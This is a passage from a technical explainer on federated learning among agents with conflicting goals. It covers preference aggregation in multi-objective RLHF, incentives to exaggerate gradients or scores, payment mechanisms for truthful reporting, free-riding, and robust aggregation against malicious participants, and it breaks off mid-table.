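Agents should first share what remains true whatever they want, and share values or policies only where their goals overlap.

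| Situation | What to share | What to keep local |
|---|---|---|
| Same transitions, known rewards, few enough states to count | Transition counts | Rewards and planning |
| Same transitions, unknown and unrelated rewards | Transition counts, if later states matter | Learning the rewards, and planning |
| Several groups with different transitions | Transition counts within each group | Rewards and planning |
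| Too many states to count, but related tasks | A starting policy or most of a network | Adaptation to the agent's own rewards |
| Everyone must use the same policy | Action values or policy updates | Raw experience |

In the first row, PF-UCBVI is the default, and PF-EFVI is worth considering only if the counts show that the agents already cover every reachable action. In the last row, the agents have to agree on whose rewards count and by how much. Otherwise, the algorithm's averaging and how often each agent visits each state will determine this. In every case, an agent should compare its own total reward with what it gets when it trains alone. Fed-UCBVI was designed to raise the average, but it left 16 agents with about eleven times the regret of a single agent training alone.

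## Training one language model on conflicting preferences

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far and its action is the next word. Groups that share one model may want different answers to the same question.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers usually teach a language model what people want through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF):

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
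2. The developers fit a *reward model*, a second network that gives each answer y a score r(y). They adjust it so that e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(y′)) matches the probability that a person prefers y to y′. An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting version.

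When people disagree, a reward model fitted to all their comparisons combines their preferences by a rule that nobody chose. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that this amounts to a Borda count, in which voters rank the options and each option earns points for its rank.

In a federation, each group keeps its preference comparisons local. The groups can train local copies of the language model and send their parameters to the server, or the server can train a single copy and ask the groups to score its answers. Groups can also train a reward model together and then adapt it. Kim's result in favour of one shared starting point also held when the preference groups differed in size.

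### FIRM: resolving conflicts within each agent

In *FIRM* (Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues, 2026), agents train local copies of a language model for several objectives that can conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked whether one may shoot a burglar, a model trained mainly for harmlessness answered no and suggested calling the police, while a model trained mainly for helpfulness answered yes and then added warnings.

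The method in *Federated Multi-Objective Learning* requires a separate update for each objective, which is expensive for large models. In FIRM, each agent combines its objectives before sending anything. Rounds follow FedAvg, but each local step has three parts:

1. The agent's model answers a batch of prompts, and M reward models score the answers, one for each objective.
2. The agent computes a gradient g_j for each objective and finds the non-negative weights λ_j, summing to one, that minimise ‖Σ λ_j · g_j‖² + β · Σ λ_j².
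3. The agent moves its model along Σ λ_j · g_j.

Agents take H local steps per round. They train and send only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter.

The β term pulls the weights toward equality because they can otherwise be very sensitive to noise. Suppose an agent's true gradients are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which should get equal weights. If noise changes them to (1.01, 0.1) and (0.99, −0.1), the second objective gets over 99% of the weight. The opposite noise gives the first objective over 99%. Noise can therefore make two agents with identical goals pull the model in different directions, which Nourzad and colleagues call *disagreement drift*. With β = 0.5, the weights in this example stay between 48% and 52%.

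Their theorem bounds the squared length of the weighted gradient, averaged over T rounds. A length of zero would mean the model is Pareto-stationary. With N agents, b prompts per batch and learning rate η, the bound is of order

log T/(ηT) + 1/(Nb) + bias + η²H² + ηH · √(M³)/(β√b)

The last term is the disagreement drift. Doubling β or quadrupling the batch size halves it, while going from two objectives to three nearly doubles it. With a fixed learning rate η, only the first term shrinks as training continues, at the 1/T rate that Nourzad and colleagues emphasise. If η falls as 1/√T, the drift disappears, but the first term then shrinks more slowly, at about 1/√T.

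The bias includes a ζ² term, where ζ is an upper bound on how far any agent's gradients can be from the average. This term grows as the agents' rewards differ more, and neither more rounds nor a smaller learning rate removes it. The guarantee is therefore weakest for agents with different goals.

The theorem also applies to objectives rather than agents. FIRM averages helpfulness over all agents into one objective, so a Pareto-stationary model may still serve one agent badly. Like other Pareto guarantees, the theorem does not specify which compromise the model reaches. With a very large β, FIRM gives every objective the same weight, and the drift term vanishes.

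The theorem covers a simplified version of FIRM that replaces PPO with a method using linear value estimates. The evidence for FIRM itself comes from small experiments. In the main one, eight agents trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model for 16 rounds. Compared with a method in which the server sets the weights, FIRM produced a more helpful and similarly harmless model.

With conciseness as a third objective, FIRM raised helpfulness from 0.48 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the server-based method reached 0.50. Harmlessness rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. In a test with an eight-billion-parameter model and two agents, helpfulness rose from 0.48 to 0.70 and harmlessness from 0.08 to 0.11.

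In nearly all the experiments, the agents used the same reward models and differed only in their prompts. In one test, half the agents used a different helpfulness model, and the results barely changed. But both models were built to measure helpfulness, and all agents used the same harmlessness model. The result is evidence that FIRM tolerates different measures of the same goal, but it doesn't show that FIRM can reconcile opposing goals.

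### APPA: combining the groups' scores

If the groups send scores instead of parameters, the server has to turn several scores for an answer into one reward. Suppose groups P and Q score three possible answers:

| Answer | P's score | Q's score | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

A model trained on the average learns to give answer X, which group Q dislikes, while a model trained on the minimum learns to give answer Y, which both groups find acceptable.

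Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, propose a rule that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. They test it on opinion surveys, where the model has to predict how a typical group would answer. Each group has a small network that predicts its own members' answers, and it scores the language model by how closely the two predictions match. A training round works as follows:

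1. The server's model answers a batch of questions, and each group g returns a score r_g between 0 and 1 for every answer.
2. The server computes each group's weight from its past average score h_g: α_g = e^(−10·h_g) / Σ e^(−10·h_k), where the sum runs over all N groups.
3. It combines the scores for each answer into one reward, R = log((1/N) · Σ e^(α_g · r_g)), and uses R in a PPO update.
4. It updates each group's history to 80% of the old value plus 20% of the group's average score in this round.

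If the groups' scores are nearly equal, the server uses their plain average instead. It measures equality with a *fairness index*, the average over questions of 1/(1 + (σ/μ)²), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the groups' scores. The server switches to the average when the index reaches 0.99, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about a tenth of the mean.

The weights are very sensitive to differences in past scores. If two groups have past scores of 0.5 and 0.7, the group with the lower score gets 88% of the weight. With many groups, each α_g is small, and R behaves almost like a weighted average.

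With few groups, the exponential can give the worse-served group less influence on the update. If the histories are 0.50 and 0.52, the weights are 55% and 45%, but when the first group scores an answer 0 and the second scores it 1, the second group still has more influence. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not favour the worse-served group on every answer. They prove that R is bounded, so PPO can use it, but they do not prove that training reaches a fair model.

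### How the rules compare in experiments

Before developing APPA, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki compared four rules in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). They trained Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's global surveys, treating each country as an agent. The adaptive rule was an early version of APPA that switched to the average at a fairness index of 0.9.

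In one task, the model ranked the possible answers by popularity. Its Borda score gives credit for every option in the right position, with more credit for the top positions. With four options, getting only the first one right scores 0.4. These are the results when the Borda score was also the training reward:

| Rule | Average over countries | Worst-off country | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
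| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The adaptive rule had the best average score, but plain averaging had a better score for the worst-off country. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's score for the worst-off country, but its table lists 0.61 as the rule's average score.

Which rule does best also depends on the training reward. When the researchers trained on Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings, the maximum rule had the best Borda scores for both the average and the worst-off country. When the model predicted the share of people choosing each option and trained on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the prediction is from the target, the rules hardly differed, with average errors between 0.03 and 0.05. Srewa and colleagues note that countries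 may agree relatively well in this survey, which would make it a mild test of conflicting preferences.

The APPA experiments used three models and added a survey of demographic groups in the United States. This table shows Borda scores for ranking answers in the global survey, with the average first and the worst-off country second:

| Model | Before training | Minimum | Average | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
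| Gemma-2-2B | 0.461 / 0.434 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.363 / 0.351 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.326 / 0.277 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.442 / 0.429 |

APPA has the best scores in every row. The paper's headline claim, an improvement of up to 28% for the worst-off group, comes from the first row, where APPA scores 0.461 and averaging scores 0.359. Averaging left that group worse off than before training, so APPA's gain over the untrained model is smaller, at 6%.

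The minimum rule does not give the best result for the worst-off country in any row. One likely reason is that the rule uses the lowest score for each answer, which may come from a different country each time, while the table reports the country with the lowest score over all questions.

In the American survey, APPA's advantage was less consistent. On the ranking task, the minimum rule was slightly better for the worst-off group with Llama and Qwen. When Qwen predicted shares, the minimum rule also had the higher average, 0.823 against 0.780.

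These results come from small models and multiple-choice questions, and the tables give one score per setting with no range over repeated runs. The targets were predictions of the groups' answers, not their actual answers. The fairness index needs particular caution because, when the models predicted shares in the global survey, it was exactly 0.0300 lower under averaging than under the minimum rule for all three models. Such an identical gap is surprising for separate training runs.

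### What a group gains by exaggerating

The FIRM and APPA experiments assume that agents report honestly. In the example with three answers, group Q can do better by lying. If it reports scores of 0, 0 and 1 instead of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the averages become 0.45, 0.25 and 0.55, so the model learns to give Z. Q's true score rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while P's falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

The minimum rule doesn't prevent this, because any group can veto an answer by scoring it 0. Q's false scores make the minimums 0 for X, 0 for Y and 0.1 for Z, so Z wins again. If P also exaggerates and reports 1, 0 and 0, every minimum is 0 and the server can't rank the answers. Averaging those same false scores leaves X and Z tied at 0.5, while the compromise Y drops to 0.

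APPA gives groups another incentive to report false scores, because low scores increase a group's later weight. Suppose two groups have the same history and one starts subtracting 0.2 from all its scores. Its ranking of the answers stays the same, but its weight gradually rises from 50% to 88%. The server cannot check the scores against the group's private data, and the false scores also make the model appear to serve that group badly.

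Agents can still benefit from lying when training rewards progress instead of low scores, though they have to tell a different lie. *FGRPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) weights agents by how much their average reward has improved on their own past results. The agents report these rewards themselves, so an agent can gain influence by falsely reporting progress.

Even when agents report honestly, the error bound in the convergence theorem includes a term that more training does not remove. This term is proportional to e^(2h/τ) · (κ² + σ²/E), where κ² measures the differences between agents' gradients, σ² is the sampling noise and E is the number of local steps. Here h is the limit on an agent's progress score, and a smaller τ lets the server concentrate weight on fewer agents. With h = 1, reducing τ from 1 to 0.5 makes the term about seven times as large.

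### The price of preventing manipulation

A training method is *strategyproof* if no one can do better by lying than by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing RLHF methods for diverse preferences are not strategyproof. One maximises average reward, and the other maximises the reward of the worst-off person.

The paper's example for the first method has two people and two answers. Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has (3/4, 0). The first person cares only about the first feature, and the second person only about the second. If both are honest, a has the higher total reward, 1 against 0.75. But the first person can pretend to dislike the second feature by reporting weights of (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). This lowers the reported total for a to 0.5, so the method chooses b. The first person's true reward rises from 0.5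 to 0.75, and the second person's falls from 0.5 to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a worst case in which one dishonest person among k reduces the average reward from nearly its maximum to almost zero by exaggerating the importance of a feature that nobody actually cares about.

Preventing all manipulation can also greatly reduce the average reward. With k groups, every strategyproof method has cases where it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, even with unlimited data. With four groups, that is 25%. The proof treats the choice of a policy as an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. The theorem implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. That voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and both options may be nearly worthless to everyone.

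The limit of 1/k describes the worst case, and actual losses can be much smaller. In the example with groups P and Q, letting P decide gives X, which has the highest average, and letting Q decide gives Z, whose average is 82% as high.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that limits the gain from lying but doesn't eliminate it. The method estimates how much each person values each feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimates consistent with the data. Medians are harder to manipulate than averages. If three people value a feature at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the third person can raise the average from 0.53 to 1.9 by reporting 5, but the median stays at 0.5.

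With d features and n comparisons per person, the gain from lying is at most of order κ · √(d/n), ignoring logarithms. Here κ is smaller when a person's comparisons cover everything the model might do. If everyone is honest, the loss in average reward is at most of order

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n) · κ*

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The same bound holds when people follow any strategy that is best for them whatever the others report.

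These theorems assume that rewards are linear in known features and that the policy can adjust each feature independently. The second assumption is strong for a language model, since it fails if making answers more helpful also makes them less harmless. The proof also relies on the median approaching the average as more people join. If 40% of people care strongly about a feature and the rest are indifferent, the median stays at zero however many people take part, so the minority's preference has no effect. The guarantee is also weak for a federation of only a few organisations, because more comparisons do not reduce the √(d/k) term. Other methods pay people to report truthfully, which requires money or something else the participants value.

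## Making honest updates worth sending

Agents that send gradients can gain by exaggerating them, even if they mean no harm, just as groups that score a language model's answers can gain by exaggerating their scores. Under FedSGD, a longer gradient has more influence on the shared model, and the server cannot see the loss from which an agent computed its gradient.

### Exaggerated gradients

Chakarov and colleagues devised the four-agent example to show this. Suppose agent A sends 6x instead of its true gradient, 2x. The gradients then cancel at x = 0.9375 instead of 1.25. A's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while C's rises from 3.69 to 5.39. The table extends the example to cases where other agents exaggerate too.

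| Who multiplies its gradient | Where training ends | A's loss | C's loss | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.25 | 1.56 | 3.69 | 0.67 |
| A by 3 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 5.39 | 0.50 |
| A by 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 8.75 | 0.27 |
| C by 10 | 1.86 | 3.47 | 2.06 | 0.12 |
| A and C by 10 | 1.46 | 2.14 | 2.86 | 0.095 |
| All four by 10 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 3.69 | 0.067 |

If A and C can each choose a factor of 1 or 10, each does better with 10, whatever the other chooses. But when both choose 10, A ends up worse off than if both had been honest. B and D, whose optima are also below 1.25, had been helping A keep the model's value low, and the exaggerated gradients leave them with almost no influence. The model therefore moves toward 1.5, where it would settle with A and C alone.

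If all four agents multiply their updates by ten, the model's fixed point returns to 1.25, and no agent can gain by lowering its factor. But training now diverges at the step size of 0.1 used so far. Gradient descent on a quadratic converges only if the step size is below 2 divided by the curvature, and the multiplied updates raise the effective curvature from 3 to 30, so each round doubles the distance from 1.25.

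Exaggeration therefore also affects the convergence theorems. Their premises still hold for the losses that the agents pretend to have, but with different constants. When A and C exaggerate tenfold, the smallest possible G² in the dissimilarity bound rises from 7.25 to 474. A server that chose its step size for the honest losses no longer has a convergence guarantee.

Without a cap on the factor, A always gains by raising it further, because a longer gradient moves the model closer to A's optimum and never past it. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, work out the gain when N agents estimate a mean. One agent that multiplies its gradients by a ends up at

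N/(a + N − 1)

times its honest distance from its own optimum. Among four agents, a factor of 5 halves the distance. Among 100, it takes a factor of 101, so a lone exaggerator in a large federation has to send conspicuously long gradients to achieve much.

Chakarov and colleagues find an equilibrium with limited exaggeration in a game with a single round. Each agent multiplies its estimate of its own mean by a factor c, and the server averages the results. An agent can overshoot here, because it scales the estimate itself. Let v be the variance of the agents' true means around their common centre, w the variance of that centre around zero, and s the sampling variance of each agent's estimate. In equilibrium, every agent uses

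c = (w + v)/(w + (v + s)/N)

With many agents, c approaches 1 + v/w. If v = w, every agent doubles its estimate, and its expected squared error is twice what it would be if all agents were honest. Agents with poor data exaggerate less because they know little about how far they are from the centre. For example, with v = w = 1, s = 4 and four agents, c is 0.89, so the agents understate their estimates.

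A large enough group loses from this equilibrium whenever the agents' means differ at all. Chakarov and colleagues conclude that large groups lose only if the means differ enough, because a slip in their formula for the honest error stops sampling noise from averaging out as agents join.

### A charge on long updates

To remove the incentive, Chakarov and colleagues have agents pay for long updates. They assume that in each round an agent with true gradient g sends

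m = a · g + b · ξ

where the factor a is at least 1 in absolute value, and ξ is random noise with mean zero and variance one. The agent chooses a and b. It may vary them at random or in response to earlier rounds, and it may also turn the gradient in another direction, provided that the update still pulls at least as hard along g as the honest one would.

After each round, agent i pays

q_t · (‖m_i‖² − average of ‖m_j‖² over the other agents)

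where q_t is a price that the server sets for round t. A negative result means that the agent receives money. The payments always sum to zero, so the server has no financial interest in how the agents behave.

At x = 1.25, the honest gradients of A, B, C and D are 2.5, 0.5, −4.5 and 1.5. C pays 17.33 · q_t, while A receives 1.33 · q_t, B receives 9.33 · q_t and D receives 6.67 · q_t. If A triples its gradient, it pays 48.67 · q_t instead of receiving 1.33 · q_t. The other agents' updates affect A's total payment, but not the 50 · q_t that the lie adds to it.

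The proof compares how much an agent gains by lying with how much it loses. Let d be the typical distance between the update and the true gradient.

1. A reward that depends smoothly on the final model can rise by at most k_t · d. The constant k_t combines how far the lie moves the model, how much that shift can grow by the end of training, and how much the agent cares.
2. The lie adds at least q_t · d² to the agent's bill.
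3. The server sets q_t = k_t/ε, where ε is the dishonesty it will tolerate. The net gain is then at most k_t · d · (1 − d/ε), which is positive only if d is below ε.

So if everyone else is honest, an agent's best update differs from its true gradient by at most ε. Over the whole run, the agent can gain at most ε times the sum of the k_t by lying. Economists call this *approximate incentive compatibility*. This result does not show that honesty remains the best reply once others exaggerate.

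### Where the payment theorems fall short

The assumption that a is at least 1 excludes agents that understate their gradients. Chen and Wang, who make a similar assumption, argue that a rational agent would not shrink its gradient because this weakens its influence. That is reasonable without payments, but with them, an agent that shortens its update by d loses at most k_t · d in reward and saves q_t · d · (‖g‖ + ‖m‖). Since q_t = k_t/ε, the saving exceeds the loss for any agent whose gradient is longer than ε, so the price that makes exaggeration unprofitable also makes understatement profitable for that agent. At x = 1.25, for example, C can cut its payment from 17.33 · q_t to 2.15 · q_t by sending half its gradient.

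The proof covers only the payment in the round when an agent lies, but the lie also moves the model, which changes every later gradient and therefore later payments. If C pushes the model to 1.5 and then reports honestly, it pays 4.33 · q_t in the next round instead of 17.33 · q_t.

**The price itself.** The constant k_t contains the square root of a product, with one factor for each remaining round:

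2 · (1 − 2γm + γ²H²)

Here γ is the learning rate, and the curvature of every agent's loss lies between m and H. For small learning rates the factor is close to 2. With γ = 0.1, it is 1.92 for the four agents, so in a run of 100 rounds the first round's price is about 10¹⁴ times the last one's. The leading 2 comes from a loose inequality, and a better proof might remove it. For now, the theorem does not provide a usable price for a long run. Chen and Wang similarly object that it bounds the gain from lying only when the number of rounds is finite.

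Chakarov and colleagues bound an honest agent's total payment by a sum whose main part grows with ζ², a cap on the difference between the squared lengths of an agent's gradient and the average gradient. Their printed bound omits the factor 1/ε from the price, so it seems to fall as the honesty requirement gets stricter, but with the factor restored it rises. Like the uniform cap on dissimilarity, ζ² does not exist for the four agents over all x. Even for x between 0 and 2, it is about 130.

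According to the convergence theorem, when every agent's reported gradient is within ε of its true gradient, the excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds. This cannot be right for a fixed ε. Suppose that training starts near 1.25 and agent A multiplies its gradient by 1.1, which distorts it by at most about 0.25. The model settles at 1.23, and its excess loss stops shrinking. The proof relies on a lemma that requires gradients to be correct on average, and exaggerated gradients are not. A weaker guarantee still holds for exact gradients. At the point where the reported gradients cancel out, the true average gradient has norm at most ε, so strong convexity limits the excess loss to ε²/(2μ).

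### The payment rule in experiments

The theorems cover only FedSGD with smooth, strongly convex losses, so Chakarov and colleagues also tested the rule on neural networks. The three tasks were recognising handwritten characters (the FeMNIST dataset), classifying the sentiment of tweets, and predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays.

| Dataset | Data holders | Training steps | Effect of exaggerating without payments |
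|---|---|---|---|
| FeMNIST | 3,597 | 10,650 | The exaggerating agent gained |
| Twitter | 2,153 | 3,550 | It gained only marginally |
| Shakespeare | 800 | 3,550 | It gained |

In each task, they combined the data holders into three agents. One agent multiplied all its gradients by a fixed factor or added noise, and the other two were honest. The learning rate was 0.06, and they averaged each FedSGD result over ten runs. They measured an agent's utility as its negative test loss minus its payments. With a high enough price, utility fell as the factor rose on FeMNIST and Shakespeare, so the agent did best by being honest. The rule also worked on Twitter, where the agent had little incentive to be dishonest even without it.

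The results were similar for FedAvg and for a version of FedSGD in which the server takes the median of each gradient entry, although neither has a proof. Exaggeration had less effect to begin with when the server used the median.

These experiments used a constant price instead of the one in the theorem. An operator would probably have to do the same, trying several prices and looking for one at which agents no longer gain by exaggerating. The experiments are good evidence that such a price can exist for a single exaggerator with two honest partners. They did not test several exaggerators at once, or an agent that shortens its updates. The agents also had different data but the same loss function, so their gradients probably conflicted less than those of agents with different goals.

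### Charging for sudden changes

Chen and Wang propose a payment rule for federations without a server, in which agents average their models with those of their neighbours in a network. After each round, neighbours compare how abruptly their models have changed course:

Δ_i = ‖x_i(t+1) − 2x_i(t) + x_i(t−1)‖²

The agent with the larger Δ pays the other the difference between their Δ values times a price. Each agent has received the models it needs to check the payment.

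The tolerated dishonesty shrinks as training goes on, so Chen and Wang can prove that the total gain from lying stays finite over infinitely many rounds. They also prove that training converges to the exact minimum. For strongly convex losses, the squared distance from the minimum falls as T^(−v), with v between 1/2 and 2/3, which is slower than the usual 1/T. They tested the rule with five agents in a ring, two of which manipulated their gradients. Without payments, the manipulation raised the training loss and lowered test accuracy on FeMNIST and Shakespeare. Payments reduced the damage, and a high price made honesty the best choice for the two manipulating agents.

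When agents have different goals, this rule has an advantage over a charge on length. After training has settled at 1.25, C's gradient is still −4.5, so a charge on length would make C pay in every further round for being honest. Under Chen and Wang's rule, C would pay almost nothing because its model has stopped moving.

The same property lets patient agents get round the rule. Suppose gradients are exact and A raises its factor from 1 to 3 over thousands of rounds. All the models then change smoothly, every Δ stays close to zero, and A pays almost nothing to move the result from 1.25 to about 0.94. This conflicts with the claim of exact convergence, which covers noiseless gradients. A pays more when gradients are noisy, because its factor also multiplies its noise, which appears in Δ.

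### Rivals, minimal contributors and free-riders

Agents have other reasons to send poor updates than wanting the model to suit them. The remedy depends on the reason.

| What the agent wants | What it can do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A model closer to its own goal | Lengthen its gradients | A charge on long or abrupt updates |
| A better model than its rivals have | Send false updates and correct for them privately | Side payments, or noisy replies to suspected cheats |
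| Enough accuracy for little data | Train on fewer records | Rewards for data |
| The model at no cost | Send back what it received | Rewards tied to measured contributions |

*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies firms that gain both when their own model improves and when their competitors' models get worse. Suppose four firms have estimates of the same number: 4, 6, 5 and 5. The honest average is 5. If the first firm adds 8 to its estimate, the server sends everybody 7. The three rivals are now off by 2, but the first firm knows that its lie raised the average by 8/4 = 2, so it subtracts 2 and gets 5.

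The liar loses nothing by damaging the others, so it has no reason to stop at 8. If it instead adds random noise with variance α², the expected squared error of every rival that trusts the average rises by α²/16. Rivals can defend themselves by giving more weight to their own estimates, but then they lose the benefit of the federation. Dorner and colleagues prove that rational firms often manipulate so strongly that collaboration becomes useless.

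One remedy is to use side payments that penalise firms whose behaviour suggests cheating. The payments cancel out on average if everyone is honest, so joining is still worthwhile. A second remedy needs no money and works when the firms estimate a mean in a single round. The server adds noise to its replies to suspected cheats, who can subtract their own manipulation from the average but can't remove the server's noise.

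For training over many rounds, Dorner and colleagues analyse only firms that add noise to their gradients, and they propose payments to discourage this. Chen and Wang object that the convergence proof requires the models to stay within a bounded region, but the suggested way of meeting another of the proof's conditions makes that region grow with the number of rounds.

An agent that pays for its data may contribute less than the group would like, even if its updates are truthful. Suppose four agents want to estimate the same mean, each record costs 0.01 and the noise variance is 4. With M records in total, each agent's expected squared error is 4/M. An agent on its own would collect 20 records, because after that another record costs more than the reduction in error is worth. In the federation, each agent stops contributing once the total reaches 20, for the same reason, although a total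 of 40 would minimize the group's combined error and cost. The shared model is therefore no more accurate than one an agent would train alone, and the agents benefit only by splitting the cost.

Any split of the 20 records is an equilibrium, including one where a single agent supplies all of them. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) gives a version of FedAvg that can choose between such equilibria without payments. In each round, every agent adjusts its number of records in the direction that improves its own payoff minus its cost, and the server weights each agent's model by that number. A small extra term that shrinks over time steers the agents toward the equilibrium that is best for the group by a measure chosen in advance. If the aim is to minimize the sum of squared contributions, each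 agent ends up supplying five records. The method cannot reach 40 records, because 40 is not an equilibrium.

The theorem requires returns and costs to have a suitable shape and agents to follow the adjustment rule. Maleki and colleagues mention an earlier approach by Blum and colleagues, in which each agent contributes as little as possible while still reaching a required payoff. That game may have no equilibrium, so contributions might never settle.

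Weighting by record counts also lets an agent exaggerate its influence by overstating how many records it has. If the four agents in the running example have equally many records and A claims three times as many as it has, the model ends up at 0.9375, just as when A tripled its gradient. A charge on update length would not detect this.

Free-riders contribute nothing to training. Dorner and colleagues cite work by Karimireddy and colleagues on agents that join without spending anything on data. In *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025) describe how such agents hide by returning the model they received, either unchanged or slightly altered, or by submitting the difference between the server's last two models as a fake gradient.

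Different goals make free-riding less attractive to some agents. If A sends zeros, the model moves from 1.25 to 1.5, and A's loss rises by 0.69. If B sends zeros, the model moves only to 1.3, and B's loss rises by 0.03. Free-riding is therefore most tempting to agents that the shared model already suits.

Charging for long updates increases the temptation to send zero. At x = 1.25, A receives 1.33 · q_t for its honest gradient and 7.58 · q_t for sending zero. Chen and Wang acknowledge that, under their own rule, malicious agents could collect payments by sending tiny gradients. They argue that free-riding doesn't reliably increase an agent's payments and always worsens its model. But an agent such as B loses little from a slightly worse model.

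The alternative is to reward each agent for what its updates contribute. According to Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, servers can test an update on validation data or compute its *Shapley value*, the average improvement it brings over all orders in which the agents could have joined. When goals differ, the measured contribution depends on whose data the server uses. At x = 1.25, C's update makes the model worse for the other three agents, so a test on their data would rate C as harmful even though C is honest.

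### Could real agents pay?

Payments require agents to put a monetary value on the model's errors, which a hospital would find hard to do for a missed diagnosis. Under Chakarov and colleagues' rule, the server also needs the agents' figures to set the price.

Organisations can at least sign a contract, pay deposits in advance and settle once at the end of training. Deciding who pays is harder. In the four-agent example, money goes from C to B, even though C likes the result least and B likes it most. C might refuse to join, or leave during training. Chen and Wang warn that stricter honesty requires higher payments, which could deter agents from taking part. The server also has to know the length of each update, but secure aggregation hides it. If agents reported the lengths themselves, someone would have to verify them.

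The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, a method from auction theory, avoids some of these problems. Each agent reports its whole loss function and pays once, for the amount its presence adds to the others' total loss. With A present, the model is at 1.25, and the other three have a total loss of 8.31. Without A, the model would be at 1.5, and their total would be 8. So A pays 0.31, in units of loss. If A reports its loss as 3x² instead, its true loss falls by 0.68, but its payment rises by 1.27. Each agent does best by reporting its true loss function, whatever the others report.

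B, C and D pay 0.01, 1.69 and 0.11. Every agent pays, and the total of about 2.1 has to leave the group, since returning it carelessly would give agents reasons to lie again. The server also has to find the best model with each agent left out in turn, which for a neural network means one extra training run per agent. That might be practical for four hospitals, but not for thousands of phones. An agent also can't write down its loss function for a neural network, so the server would need that agent's honest cooperation in every one of those runs.

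Software agents could pay each other automatically. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that hold funds and release them under fixed rules. A contract could split 100 tokens among agents whose updates improved validation accuracy by at least 2%. Each operation costs a fee, so paying agents after each of 10,650 training steps could cost more in fees than the payments are worth. The contract guarantees only that its rule is applied, so an agent can still be paid for a false update that satisfies the rule.

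Software agents are also easy to copy. Suppose A joins the federation three times and each copy sends the honest gradient, 2x. The model ends at 0.9375, as it did when A tripled its gradient, but no single update is too long. Under the charge on length, the three copies together receive 18.5 · q_t per round once training has settled, while a single honest A receives 1.33 · q_t. No price q_t fixes this, so a federation that pays software agents has to verify who controls each one before training starts.

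## Resisting malicious agents without excluding honest ones

Payments only influence agents that care about losing money. The server has to limit the damage from malicious agents through the way it combines updates, even though an attacker and an honest agent with an unusual goal can send the same update.

### One set of updates, five explanations

Suppose that at most one of agents A to D is malicious, and that the four send the same updates as in the running example. A malicious agent has invented its loss function. The server's goal is to minimize the honest agents' average objective, but the location of that minimum depends on which agent, if any, is malicious.

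| Malicious agent | Best model for the honest agents |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25 |
| A | 1.5 |
| B | 1.3 |
| C | 0.5 |
| D | 1.4 |

The server receives the same numbers in all five cases, so it has to pick one model for all of them. Its safest choice is x = 1.06, where the honest agents' average loss is 0.32 above its minimum whether the malicious agent is A or C. Any other x gives a higher loss in one of these two cases.

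Collecting more records would make a false update stand out only if the honest agents shared a goal.

### Rules that limit an agent's influence

Averaging gives no protection against malicious agents, because one agent that can send any number can move the average anywhere. *Robust aggregation* replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. The operator first chooses f, the number of malicious agents that the rule should withstand.

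The **median** works on each parameter separately. The server sorts the n values it received and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if n is even. For the **trimmed mean**, the server sorts the same values, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest. With four agents and f = 1, the two rules are identical.

**Nearest-neighbour mixing** prepares the updates for such a rule:

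1. For each update, the server finds the n − f updates closest to it, counting the update itself.
2. It replaces the update with the average of those n − f updates.
3. It applies the median, the trimmed mean or another robust rule to the n averages.

At x = 1.25, the gradients of A, B, C and D are 2.5, 0.5, −4.5 and 1.5. Their average is zero, but their median is 1, so the server moves the model to the left. Mixing replaces the gradients of A, B and D with their average, 1.5, and replaces C's with −0.83. The median is then 1.5, which moves the model further left.

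**Clipping** is gentler. If an update is more than a set distance from a reference point, such as the previous aggregate, the server moves it back to that distance. It then averages all the updates. In the table, the reference point is zero, the distance is 2, all four agents are honest, and f = 1.

| Rule | Where training ends | A's loss | C's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
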